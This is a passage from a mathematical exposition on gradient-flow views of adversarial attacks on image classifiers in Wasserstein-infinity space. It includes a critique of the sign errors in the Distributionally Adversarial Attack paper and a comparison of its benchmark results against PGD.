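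The definition of an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope involves only distances, so it carries over from points to distributions with bounded support. For a fixed classifier and label, the energy of one input is $E(x)=-\ell(x)$, and the energy of a distribution is $\mathcal{E}(\mu)=\int E\,d\mu$. As before, the speed $|\mu'|(t)$ of a path $\mu_t$ may not exceed one, and the energy must fall at least as fast as the metric slope $|\partial\mathcal{E}|(\mu_t)$. Speed and slope are now measured in $W_\infty$, and the proof of the equivalence expresses both in terms of single inputs.

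### A probability measure on trajectories

A path of distributions records how much mass is in each place at each time, but not which mass went where. A probability measure $\eta$ on continuous trajectories $u:[0,T]\to\mathbb{R}^d$ supplies the missing information. It represents the path if a trajectory drawn at random from $\eta$ has a position at time $t$ that follows $\mu_t$:

$$(e_t)_\#\eta=\mu_t\quad\text{for every }t,\qquad\text{where } e_t(u)=u(t).$$

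If each of $N$ samples follows a trajectory $u_i$, then $\eta=\frac1N\sum_i\delta_{u_i}$.

The mathematician Stefano Lisini proved that every absolutely continuous path in $W_p$ has such a representation when $p$ is finite and greater than 1. He later extended the result to a wider family of transport distances, as *Absolutely continuous and BV-curves in 1-Wasserstein spaces* (2022) recounts, and that family includes $W_\infty$. *Three superposition principles* (2015) gives a different proof for every $p$ above 1, again including $p=\infty$. For a Lipschitz path in $W_\infty$, the trajectories are Lipschitz too, and

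$$|\mu'|(t)=\eta\text{-}\operatorname{ess\,sup}\,|u'|(t)\quad\text{for almost every }t.$$

The fastest trajectories therefore set the speed of the distribution.

The equality of speeds matters because many sets of trajectories can produce the same distributions. Suppose the mass is spread evenly around a circle and the distribution never changes. Trajectories that all rotate around the circle reproduce it at every moment, but their speed is positive while the distribution's speed is zero. The equality leaves only trajectories that stand still. For finite $p$, *On the differential structure of metric measure spaces and applications* (2012) describes Lisini's result as variational because it selects trajectories of minimal energy.

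For $p=1$ there may be no trajectories. Take $\mu_t=(1-t)\delta_0+t\,\delta_1$, which removes mass from 0 and adds it at 1. The $W_1$ distance between times $s$ and $t$ is $|t-s|$, so the path has speed one. But a continuous trajectory from 0 to 1 has to pass through the points in between, where there is never any mass. $W_\infty$ excludes such paths. This one is not continuous in $W_\infty$, because some mass has to move a distance of 1 between any two different times.

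### From trajectories to a velocity field

Several trajectories may pass through the same point $x$ at time $t$ with different velocities. Let $\eta_{x,t}$ be the conditional distribution of trajectories given that $u(t)=x$. The velocity field is their average velocity,

$$v_t(x)=\int u'(t)\,d\eta_{x,t}(u).$$

To see that it satisfies the continuity equation, take a smooth function $\varphi$ with bounded values and a bounded gradient. Then

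$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi\,d\mu_t=\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi(u(t))\,d\eta(u)=\int\nabla\varphi(u(t))\cdot u'(t)\,d\eta(u)=\int\nabla\varphi\cdot v_t\,d\mu_t.$$

The speeds have a common bound, so we can differentiate inside the integral. The last step groups the trajectories by position. Since $\nabla\varphi$ is the same for all trajectories at $x$, only their average velocity $v_t(x)$ affects the result. The resulting equation is the weak form of the continuity equation for $v_t$. An average of velocities is never longer than the longest of them, so $\|v_t(x)\|\le|\mu'|(t)$ for almost all the mass.

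Weigand and colleagues also prove the converse. Suppose that $v_t$ has a bounded essential supremum, that it solves the continuity equation with $\mu_t$, and that the path is narrowly continuous, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function varies continuously with time. Then the path is Lipschitz in $W_\infty$, with speed at most $\operatorname{ess\,sup}\|v_t\|$. They start from Lisini's result for finite exponents, which gives

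$$W_p(\mu_s,\mu_t)\le\int_s^t\|v_r\|_{L^p(\mu_r)}\,dr\le\int_s^t\operatorname{ess\,sup}\|v_r\|\,dr.$$

The right side does not depend on $p$, so letting $p$ tend to infinity gives the same bound for $W_\infty$.

In infinite-dimensional spaces, these arguments need extra conditions. The Radon–Nikodým property ensures that Lipschitz trajectories have a velocity at almost every time. The converse also needs the bounded approximation property, under which linear operators with finite-dimensional range can approximate the identity. The input space $\mathbb{R}^d$ has both properties.

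Together, the two results show that the averaged field has the lowest top speed of any field that moves the distribution along the given path. Aldrigo (2026), in *Isoperimetric minimizing movements and AC curves in spaces of measures*, gives a self-contained proof of this correspondence for Euclidean space. The paper also shows that $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)$ is the lowest top speed at which a velocity field can carry $\mu$ to $\nu$ in one unit of time. For example, if half the mass goes from 0 to 1 and half from 4 to 7, the two halves can travel at speeds 1 and 3, so the distance is 3.

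### Why the slope of the average is the average of the slopes

The other quantity in the definition is the slope of $\mathcal{E}$ at $\mu$. To find it, compare $\mu$ with the lowest-energy distribution within a small $W_\infty$ distance $\tau$, and write $\mathcal{E}_\tau(\mu)$ for that lowest energy. A $W_\infty$ adversary does no better than separate attacks on each input, so the lowest-energy distribution comes from moving each input to its own best point $r_\tau(x)$ within distance $\tau$. Hence

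$$\frac{\mathcal{E}(\mu)-\mathcal{E}_\tau(\mu)}{\tau}=\int\frac{E(x)-E(r_\tau(x))}{\tau}\,d\mu(x).$$

As $\tau$ tends to zero, the integrand tends to the slope of $E$ at $x$. If the loss has a bounded gradient, the integrand stays below that bound, and dominated convergence allows the limit to pass inside the integral. The result is

$$|\partial\mathcal{E}|(\mu)=\int|\partial E|\,d\mu=\int\|\nabla\ell\|_*\,d\mu.$$

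Under $W_2$, the slope is the root mean square of the gradient norm because the attacker can move inputs farther where the loss is steep and less where it is flat. $W_\infty$ applies the same distance limit to every input, so the slope is the mean of the gradient norm.

The logistic regression model with weights $(2,-3,1)$ gives three inputs scores of 0.7, 7 and $-7$ for the correct label. Under the max norm, the slope at each input is 6 times the probability of the wrong label, or 1.99, 0.005 and 5.99. The average loss starts to rise at the mean of these slopes, 2.66. All three inputs move at speed one, including the second, which has almost no gradient. In the $W_2$ flow, their initial speeds were 1.24, 0.003 and 3.74.

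### The equivalence theorem

Let $\mu_t$ be a Lipschitz path in $W_\infty$ and let $\eta$ be a trajectory measure from Lisini's theorem. For a continuously differentiable loss with a bounded gradient, Theorem 4.19 of Weigand and colleagues states that $\mu_t$ is an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope exactly when almost every trajectory satisfies the differential inclusion for a single input, which permits only the velocities of length at most one that raise the loss fastest. (The full theorem also allows the energy to have a convex part that is not smooth.)

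Suppose first that almost every trajectory satisfies the inclusion. Its energy then falls at exactly the rate of the slope:

$$E(u(t))-E(u(s))=-\int_s^t|\partial E|(u(r))\,dr.$$

Averaging over $\eta$ and exchanging the order of integration gives

$$\mathcal{E}(\mu_t)-\mathcal{E}(\mu_s)=-\int_s^t\int|\partial E|\,d\mu_r\,dr=-\int_s^t|\partial\mathcal{E}|(\mu_r)\,dr.$$

This is the required rate of descent for the distribution. Since no trajectory moves faster than one, the distribution doesn't either.

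For the other direction, suppose that $\mu_t$ is an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope. Its speed is at most one, so by Lisini's equality, almost every trajectory has a speed of at most one at almost every time. Such a trajectory cannot lower its energy faster than the slope at its position. The average energy must fall at least as fast as the average of these slopes, so almost every trajectory must descend at its own maximum rate. For example, with two equally weighted inputs of slope 2 and 4, the average energy has to fall at rate 3. If the first input's energy fell at only 1.5, the second's would have to fall at 4.5, which exceeds its limit of 4. By the definition of the dual norm, a velocity of length at most one that attains the maximum rate satisfies the inclusion.

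The theorem also determines the velocity field. At any point, the velocities that satisfy the inclusion form a convex set, so their average satisfies it too. For the max norm, the flow of the distribution is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\mu_t}{\partial t}+\mathrm{div}(v_t\mu_t)=0,\qquad (v_t)_i(x)\begin{cases}=\mathrm{sign}(\partial_i\ell(x)) & \text{if }\partial_i\ell(x)\ne0,\\ \in[-1,1] & \text{if }\partial_i\ell(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

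*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) derives the same coordinate rule for sign-gradient optimisation of a single point. Conversely, any narrowly continuous path of distributions with bounded support that solves this equation is an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope, because the velocity bound keeps the path's speed at or below one and the expected loss rises at the rate $\int\|\nabla\ell\|_1d\mu_t$, which equals the slope.

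Weigand and colleagues show that in finite dimensions, if the loss is continuously differentiable, at least one $\infty$-curve of maximal slope starts from every distribution with bounded support and finite energy. For a finite dataset and a loss with a Lipschitz gradient, IFGSM approximates such a curve. The attack runs separately on each of the $N$ samples for a total time $\varepsilon$, so clipping has no effect. Each sample's path converges to a single-input curve along a subsequence of step sizes, and one subsequence works for all the samples because there are finitely many. Pairing each sample with its limit gives a coupling whose largest distance tends to zero, so at every time the attacked dataset converges in $W_\infty$ to an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope.

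### One point of mass can split

Put all the mass at the origin of the plane, use the max norm, and let the energy be $x_1$. Let half the mass follow $(-t,0)$ and half $(-t,-t)$:

$$\mu_t=\tfrac12\,\delta_{(-t,0)}+\tfrac12\,\delta_{(-t,-t)}.$$

The earlier non-uniqueness example showed that both trajectories are steepest paths for a single input. The trajectory measure of the path of distributions gives each of them weight one half, so the path is an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope by the equivalence theorem.

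The mass can also spread out continuously. If each particle follows $(-t,st)$ with $s$ drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$, then at time $t$ the distribution is uniform on a vertical segment of length $2t$. Its velocity field is $v_t(x)=(-1,\,x_2/t)$. The energy is still $-t$, so spreading makes no difference to the attacker.

The field $(-1,x_2/t)$ changes ever more steeply with $x_2$ as $t$ approaches zero, so the equation $x'=v_t(x)$ has infinitely many solutions that leave the origin. In the $W_2$ flow, by contrast, a smooth velocity field keeps particles together. IFGSM sends all the mass along $(-t,0)$ in this example, so the mass never splits.

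### When the velocity field is unique

Even when the path of distributions is known, more than one field of minimal speed may produce it. Consider inputs with three pixels, the energy $x_1$ and the max norm. The mass starts evenly spread around the unit circle in the $(x_2,x_3)$ plane, and the whole circle drifts towards lower $x_1$ at speed one. The velocity fields

$$(-1,0,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-1,-x_3,x_2)$$

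both produce this path, because rotating an evenly filled circle leaves it unchanged. Both have max-norm length 1 at every point of the circle, so they have the same cost for every exponent $p$. Half the inputs could also rotate one way and half the other. The average velocity would then be $(-1,0,0)$ everywhere, although no input moves with that velocity.

Under the Euclidean norm, these fields have lengths 1 and $\sqrt2$, so only the pure drift is minimal. This norm is strictly convex, meaning that the midpoint of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than they are. The max norm isn't strictly convex, since $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have length 1 and so does their midpoint $(-1,0)$.

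With a strictly convex norm and a finite $p>1$, the minimal field is unique. If two different fields both had the smallest $L^p$ norm, their average would also solve the continuity equation, which is linear in the velocity, and would have an even smaller $L^p$ norm. Weigand and colleagues add that almost all trajectories passing through a point at the same time then have the same velocity. In Euclidean space, a Lipschitz path in $W_p$ is thus a mixture of trajectories that solve the ordinary differential equation $x'=v_t(x)$. *The superposition principle for the continuity equation with singular flux* (2025) reviews this representation.

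For $p=\infty$, a strictly convex norm is not enough to determine the velocity field uniquely, because the $W_\infty$ speed depends only on the maximum speed of the mass. Suppose half the mass lies evenly around a fixed circle in the plane, and the other half is a single point moving away at speed one. The mass on the circle can stand still or rotate at any speed up to one without changing the path of distributions or its $W_\infty$ speed.

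Steepest descent removes this particular freedom wherever the gradient is not zero. Under the Euclidean norm, the inclusion then allows only the velocity $\nabla\ell/\|\nabla\ell\|$. Under the max norm, the velocity is still undetermined in coordinates where the partial derivative is zero.

### Labels and the stopping time

For labelled data, the trajectories run through pairs $(x,y)$. The infinite cost of changing a label turns $W_\infty$ into a distance $D$ between labelled distributions, and Lisini's theorem also covers distances that can be infinite. A trajectory with bounded speed covers only a finite distance, so its label can never change, not even gradually when the labels are numbers. In Theorem 5.9 of Weigand and colleagues, the inclusion becomes

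$$u'(t)\in\Big(\arg\max_{\|v\|\le1}\nabla_x\ell(h(x),y)\cdot v,\;0\Big)\quad\text{at }u(t)=(x,y),$$

with the zero in the place of the label's velocity. As in the $W_2$ flow, each class has its own continuity equation, but under $D$ each class can use the full distance $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do.

The theorem enforces the budget by stopping the flow at $T=\varepsilon$. At a speed of at most one, the distribution travels a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ in that time:

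$$D(\mu_0,\mu_\varepsilon)\le\int_0^\varepsilon|\mu'|(t)\,dt\le\varepsilon.$$

The attacker therefore knows the stopping time in advance, whereas in the $W_2$ flow it depends on the lengths of the gradients. Some inputs may use less than the full budget because they reach a peak early or reverse direction.

### A steepest path need not end at the worst distribution

According to the paper's abstract, $\infty$-curves characterise the inner optimisation task of adversarial training. But Theorem 5.9 characterises only the path and doesn't show that the path's endpoint maximises the expected loss.

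In simple cases, the whole distribution follows the flow. In the earlier Gaussian example with the loss $x^2/2$, with the tails cut off to make the support bounded, every input except 0 moves outward at speed one. At time 0.1, this movement has produced the best pointwise attack with a budget of 0.1, and the density has a gap between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

On the two-peaked loss that trapped the $W_2$ flow, the data again stop at the lower peak, although the higher peak is within the budget and every trajectory satisfies the inclusion at all times.

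### Continuing after the budget runs out

Practical attacks often run for longer than $\varepsilon$ and clip each input to a box around its starting point. For a single input, the convergence theorem for IFGSM covers this case. For distributions, Weigand and colleagues offer a conjecture. They add a term to the energy that is zero while $D(\mu_0,\mu)\le\varepsilon$ and infinite otherwise, and they strongly suspect that almost every trajectory then follows the single-input flow for the energy

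$$E_{u_0}(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\ell(h(x),y)&\text{if }\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon,\\+\infty&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_0=(x_0,y_0)$ is the trajectory's own starting point.

Their equivalence theorem does not cover this case, because the new energy is not the average of one fixed function. Two inputs at the same point may have started in different places and have different distances left to travel.

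As stated, the conjecture is false when inputs can trade places. The limit on $D$ concerns the best coupling between the original and current distributions, which need not pair each input with its own starting point. Take two equally weighted inputs with the same label, at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with the max norm and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Let the loss be $x_1+(0.3-x_1)x_2$ near the path of input A and $1-x_1+(0.7-x_1)x_2$ near the path of input B. The two paths never meet, so a single smooth loss can agree with both formulas. The sign-gradient flow then gives these positions:

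| Time | Input A | Input B | Distance of each from its start | $D(\mu_0,\mu_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | $(0.3,0.3)$ | $(0.7,-0.3)$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | $(0.5,0.1)$ | $(0.5,-0.1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | $(0.6,0)$ | $(0.4,0)$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After time 0.5, the optimal coupling pairs each input with the other's starting point, and the distance $D$ falls. The distribution stays within the budget, so the added term never stops it, and the path is an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope for the constrained energy. But both inputs end up 0.6 from where they started, outside the boxes in the conjecture.

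The problem disappears for a finite dataset if inputs with the same label are all more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The boxes around their starting points then do not overlap, and a continuous trajectory cannot jump from one box to another while the distribution stays within budget. The proof of the equivalence theorem therefore works for each box separately, and the conjecture holds. With a budget of 8/255 in the max norm, any two images of the same class need to differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, which rules out only near-duplicates. For a continuous data distribution, the boxes always overlap, so the constraint would have to apply to each trajectory directly, as clipping does in IFGSM.

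## Does it help if adversarial examples influence one another?

In the flows described so far, each input follows its own loss gradient, regardless of where the other inputs are. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, adds a term to the energy that makes the inputs interact. The gradient-flow view of attacks started with this work. For the same number of gradient computations, DAA fooled a handwritten-digit classifier and a clothing classifier more often than PGD did, but it gained almost nothing on colour photographs. The improvement probably came from a more varied search. The energy in the paper can't explain it, because a correct derivation gives the opposite kind of interaction.

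### An energy that favours concentration

The attacker in DAA maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\mu)=\int\ell\,d\mu+c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p)=\int\log\frac{\mu}{p}\,d\mu.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the density $\mu$ differs from a reference density $p$, and $c$ sets its weight. Zheng and colleagues wanted the adversarial distribution to move away from the original data, because earlier studies had found adversarial examples mainly in regions where data are rare.

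They choose a density $p$ proportional to $e^{-\ell}$. With the cross-entropy loss, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. So $p$ describes the classifier more than the data, because it is high wherever the classifier is confident, including on meaningless images that the classifier labels as a 3.

Since $\log p=-\ell$ up to a constant, the energy simplifies to

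$$\mathcal{J}(\mu)=(1+c)\int\ell\,d\mu+c\int\log\mu\,d\mu+\text{constant}.$$

The second integral is minus the entropy, so it is large when the mass is concentrated. The velocity of steepest ascent is $(1+c)\nabla\ell+c\nabla\log\mu$, and the continuity equation becomes

$$\frac{\partial\mu_t}{\partial t}+(1+c)\,\mathrm{div}(\mu_t\nabla\ell)=-c\,\Delta\mu_t.$$

The minus sign on the right runs diffusion backwards, so it concentrates the distribution instead of smoothing it out. If the loss is flat and the data start as a normal distribution with variance 1, the variance at time $t$ is $1-2ct$. The distribution collapses to a point at $t=1/(2c)$, and the flow cannot continue. For less regular starting densities, a solution may not exist even for a short time, because running diffusion backwards magnifies fine detail without limit.

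The attacker maximizes the energy, so making it convex in $\mu$ does not guarantee a unique solution, contrary to the paper's argument for convexity. Strict convexity makes only a minimum unique. For example, the convex function $x^2$ has two maxima on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, one at each end. With an arbitrarily small $W_2$ budget, an attacker can also divide the space into tiny cells and gather the mass in each cell at one point. The KL divergence of the result from $p$ is infinite. Every budget above zero therefore allows infinitely many distributions of infinite energy, and the energy can't be used to rank them by how much they damage the classifier. A finite dataset already has its mass concentrated at points, so its energy is infinite before the attack begins.

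The paper's claim that a stopped $W_2$ flow gives the worst distribution therefore cannot justify DAA. The claim does not hold in general even for the plain expected loss.

### Two sign errors turn attraction into repulsion

A set of particles has no density, so an algorithm cannot compute $\nabla\log\mu$ directly. Zheng and colleagues therefore average the velocity over nearby particles, a technique from Stein variational gradient descent, which moves particles until they resemble samples from a chosen distribution. The average uses a kernel, a function $K(x,x')$ that is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Their kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/b)$, where $b$ sets its width.

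For the KL term, steepest ascent has velocity $\nabla\log\mu-\nabla\log p$. Averaging it with the kernel and integrating by parts gives

$$\int K(x,x')\big(\nabla\log\mu(x')-\nabla\log p(x')\big)d\mu(x')=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\big[K(x,x')\nabla\log p(x')+\nabla_{x'}K(x,x')\big].$$

The right side no longer contains the unknown density of the particles, and an average over the particles can replace the expectation. But the formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, so it gives the velocity that lowers the KL divergence, whereas the attacker is supposed to raise it.

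Another sign changes when the paper turns this formula into an algorithm. The final update has $\nabla\ell$ where the intermediate formula has $\nabla\log p$, although $\nabla\log p=-\nabla\ell$. The signs of the two parts of the interaction are as follows:

| Formula | Neighbours' loss gradients, $K\nabla\ell$ | Kernel gradient, $\nabla_{x'}K$ | Effect of the kernel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ascent on the KL divergence | $+$ | $-$ | Particles attract |
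| Intermediate formula in the paper | $-$ | $+$ | Particles repel |
| Final update | $+$ | $+$ | Particles repel |

The kernel gradient is $\frac{2}{b}(x-x')K(x,x')$, which points from the neighbour $x'$ towards $x$, so adding it pushes $x$ away from the neighbour. Suppose two particles sit at 0 and 1 on a line where the loss is flat, with $b=1$ and $c=1$. The final update, averaged over both particles, gives the particle at 0 a velocity of $-e^{-1}\approx-0.37$, away from its neighbour. Correct ascent on the KL divergence gives $+0.37$, towards the neighbour.

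The final update does have a coherent interpretation, though it is not the one in the paper. Its interaction term is exactly the Stein variational velocity for a density $q$ proportional to $e^{\ell}$, which is high where the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The particles climb the loss and also spread out like samples from $q$. The matching energy is

$$\int\ell\,d\mu-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,q)=(1+c)\int\ell\,d\mu-c\int\log\mu\,d\mu+\text{constant}.$$

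The two sign errors turn an ill-posed problem into a well-posed one. The entropy term now favours spreading, diffusion runs forwards, and the energy is strictly concave. On a bounded set of inputs with a bounded loss, its unique maximiser is the density proportional to $e^{(1+c)\ell/c}$.

Even so, the algorithm is only a heuristic for this energy. It smooths the KL part of the velocity with the kernel but not the loss part, so their sum isn't the gradient of the energy in either geometry. It then keeps only the signs of that sum and clips each image to its own box. No convergence theorem covers this combination. Each image still stays within the budget, though, so any misclassified image is a valid adversarial example regardless of how the attack found it.

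### The two updates and the minibatches

The variant called DAA-BLOB, after the "Lagrangian blob" method for simulating flows with particles, puts the interaction inside the sign of a PGD step. For a minibatch of $M$ images with labels $y_1,\dots,y_M$, write $\ell_j$ for the loss of image $j$ on its own label. The update is

$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Clip}\Big(x_i+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla\ell_i(x_i)+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^M\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla\ell_j(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big).$$

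The other variant, DAA-DGF, starts from the discrete gradient flow, the time-stepping scheme that trades energy against squared $W_2$ distance. The paper splits this objective into two parts. The loss part correctly contributes $(1+c)\nabla\ell$, although one intermediate line has the wrong sign. In the other part, the paper adds the integral of $\log\mu$ to the transport penalty, as a scheme for lowering the energy would. For ascent they should have opposite signs, so the entropy again works in the wrong direction for the stated energy. After further approximations, the update is

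$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Clip}\Big(x_i+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla\ell_i(x_i)-\frac{2\gamma c}{1+c}\sum_{j=1}^M\Big(\frac{d_{ij}}{\lambda}-1\Big)e^{-d_{ij}/\lambda}(x_i-x_j)\Big)\Big),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between images $i$ and $j$. Images repel each other when $d_{ij}<\lambda$ and attract each other weakly when they are farther apart. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ come from Lagrange multipliers in the transport problem. The algorithm fixes $\gamma$ instead of solving for the multipliers it replaces, so the sum only loosely approximates a transport gradient.

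Ideally every test image would interact with every other, but with 10,000 images that takes 100 million kernel values per step, so Zheng and colleagues divide the test set into minibatches of 100 to 200 images. With 200 in each, a step takes 2 million kernel values. The attack starts from the original images or from random points in their boxes, and runs in several rounds. At the start of each round it shuffles the images into new minibatches, so each image gets new neighbours, then takes a fixed number of steps.

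DAA reduces to PGD if $c=0$, because the interaction disappears, or if $M=1$, because an image then has only itself as a neighbour. With $M=1$, the DGF sum is zero. In BLOB, the kernel equals 1 and its gradient is zero, which leaves $(1+c)\nabla\ell$. This has the same sign as $\nabla\ell$, so the step is the same as in PGD, and someone with a single image to alter gains nothing from DAA. The intermediate formula in the paper would instead give $(1-c)\nabla\ell$, and the attack would lower the loss with $c=1.1$, the value Zheng and colleagues used on MNIST.

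The kernel in BLOB does not depend on labels, whereas the flows for labelled data treat each class separately. If a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 are neighbours, a gradient that makes the 3 look more like an 8 raises the loss on the 3, but the same gradient may strengthen the correct prediction when applied to the 8.

### How a weak interaction can change the attack

The interaction looks negligible at first. Zheng and colleagues set the kernel width to $b=m^2/\log M$, where $m$ is the median distance between images in the minibatch, so two images at that distance have a kernel value of $1/M$. If $M=200$, $c=1.1$ and all the images are at the median distance from one another, the gradients of the other 199 images have a combined weight of about 0.5% of that of each image's own gradient.

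The repulsion matters more, because the update keeps only signs. Under the same assumption, it adds to each pixel

$$\frac{2c\log M}{M\,m^2}$$

times the difference between that pixel and its average over the minibatch. For handwritten digits on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, $m$ is about 10, so a pixel that is 0.5 brighter than average gets a push of about 0.0003. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, put most partial derivatives of the loss on such images between 0.00001 and 0.0001. At many pixels, the repulsion can therefore outweigh the loss gradient and determine the direction of a full step.

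Whether this influence helps depends on how informative the gradient is. Where the loss is almost flat, the gradient's sign is a poor guide to the loss several steps away, and a different direction may lead to a peak that PGD would miss. But overriding a gradient that reliably points uphill wastes a step.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two attacks on ten digits on which DAA fooled the classifier but PGD did not, even after 50 random starts. PGD scattered its changes across each image, while DAA concentrated them around the digit. The repulsion could produce this pattern, since almost every image is black near the edges, so pixels there differ little from the average. But the ten digits were all successes for DAA, so they don't show how often the pattern leads to an error.

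### Results against PGD

The main tests used two models that Mądry and colleagues had made robust by adversarial training. One classifies MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the other classifies CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Mądry's group at MIT, MadryLab, kept the weights secret for a public attack competition and later released them. Zheng and colleagues trained a third model themselves, with PGD, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the MNIST format.

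The table gives the accuracy after each attack with the cross-entropy loss, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. When an attack had several random starts, an image counted as correctly classified only if the attack failed from every start.

| Dataset and budget | Steps and starts | PGD | DAA-BLOB | DAA-DGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 200 steps, 50 random starts | 89.49% | 88.79% | 88.92% |
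| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 100 steps, 10 random starts | 68.54% | 65.70% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 steps, one run from the original image | 45.09% | 44.98% | 45.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 100 steps, one run from the original image | 14.59% | 14.43% | 14.52% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so BLOB fooled the model on 70 more images than PGD on MNIST, 284 more on Fashion-MNIST and 11 more on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget. The advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the attacks used a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The model's accuracy was then 46.27% under PGD and 46.30% under BLOB.

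Zheng and colleagues conjecture that colour photographs are too complex and sparse for a minibatch to represent their distribution. That is possible, but the result would look the same if PGD already followed useful gradients on CIFAR-10 and changing its direction helped less.

The paper's comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gives little evidence about whether the interaction helps. With a budget of 2/255, DAA cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained model to 16.43%, while a random start followed by FGSM left it at about 70%, but DAA took 50 steps to FGSM's one. The paper notes that models trained against single-step attacks are vulnerable to multi-step ones. It reports no result for 50-step PGD on this model, so the extra steps could account for most or all of the difference.

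Another group, Liu and Tsang, also found the advantage on the two simpler datasets. They built on the published code and averaged five single runs of each attack. The MNIST model's accuracy was 92.79% under PGD and 90.56% under BLOB. A Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy was 71.21% under PGD and 67.98% under BLOB.

Liu and Tsang also used the interaction in their own attack, which replaces the sign of each coordinate of the update with an integer that preserves the coordinate's relative size, so that pixels with large partial derivatives move farther. On MNIST, this rounding lowered the average accuracy to 92.33% for PGD and 90.15% for BLOB, a drop of about 0.4 points for each. The interaction still lowered accuracy by a little over 2 points.

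### Was it the distribution or the search?

DAA clips every image to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the adversarial distribution lies within a $W_\infty$ distance of $\varepsilon$ of the data. Under that constraint, no distributional adversary can do better than the best separate attacks on each image. If DAA fools the classifier on an image where PGD fails, PGD has missed an adversarial example within the same $\varepsilon$. Interaction between the examples can therefore only help to find adversarial examples that already exist within that distance.

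If the benefit comes from search, giving PGD more attempts should close the gap. On MNIST it mostly does. Zheng and colleagues report about 92.5% for a single run of PGD and 90.5% for one of DAA, and the gap falls from 2 points to 0.7 when each gets 50 random starts. On Fashion-MNIST the gap shrinks less, from 3.9 points with single runs to 2.8 with ten starts.

Interaction saved a lot of computation on MNIST, but separate attacks have since lowered the same model's accuracy further by searching much longer. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) cites a tuned PGD attack that reduced it to 88.21%, below both the 88.79% in the table and the 88.56% in the conference version of the DAA paper. The attack used 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps, or 180 times as many gradient computations per image as the 50 runs of 200 steps in DAA.

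MadryLab's *MNIST Challenge* (2017) kept a public leaderboard for attacks with full access to the model until 2022. These entries show how the record developed:

| Attack | Submitted | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Attack on the logit difference for the best target label | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| DAA | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| DAA, merging several hyperparameter settings | January 2019 | 88.56% |
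| Adaptive DAA | February 2019 | 88.06% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Three months before DAA, an attack that chose the best wrong label for each image had come within six images of DAA's result. This contradicts the paper's claim that DAA was the only attack based on first derivatives to outperform PGD under a max-norm budget. Merging the results of several DAA settings added another 23 images that fooled the model, as one would expect if different settings explore different paths.

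Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It beat the original DAA, which suggests that gradients on this MNIST model are often misleading. Adaptive DAA still did better than Square Attack and finished third, so interaction between samples remained competitive. The ranking is weak evidence about which idea is best, because the scores of all entries from May 2018 onwards differ by at most 85 images and the leaderboard doesn't list how much computation each attack used.

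On CIFAR-10, DAA lost its lead to attacks that perturb each image separately. In August 2018, MadryLab's *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017) ranked DAA first because it lowered the model's accuracy to 44.71%, compared with 45.21% for PGD with 20 steps and ten random starts. Tashiro and colleagues reached 44.45% with only 20 runs of 20 steps. Before each run, their method takes two steps that push the image's logits in a random direction, so PGD starts from a point where the model's output is already unusual. Ordinary random starts with the same amount of computation left accuracy at 46.06%. A longer version of Tashiro and colleagues' attack reached 44.00%, slightly below the 44.03% of MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn.

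Tashiro and colleagues measured the variety on a robust CIFAR-10 model. The average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with their method and 0.38 with uniform random starts. Random noise changes the pixels but hardly changes the logits. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) produces variety without restarts by combining each gradient with earlier search directions for the same image, and like Tashiro and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a second image.

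On the MNIST model, however, diverse starting points improved on ordinary random starts by only 0.10 points, from 90.31% to 90.21%. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) found that the number of restarts mattered much more on this model than the choice of loss. Even from a better starting point, PGD soon returns to the same uninformative gradients. BLOB may still help in such cases because it changes the direction at every step.

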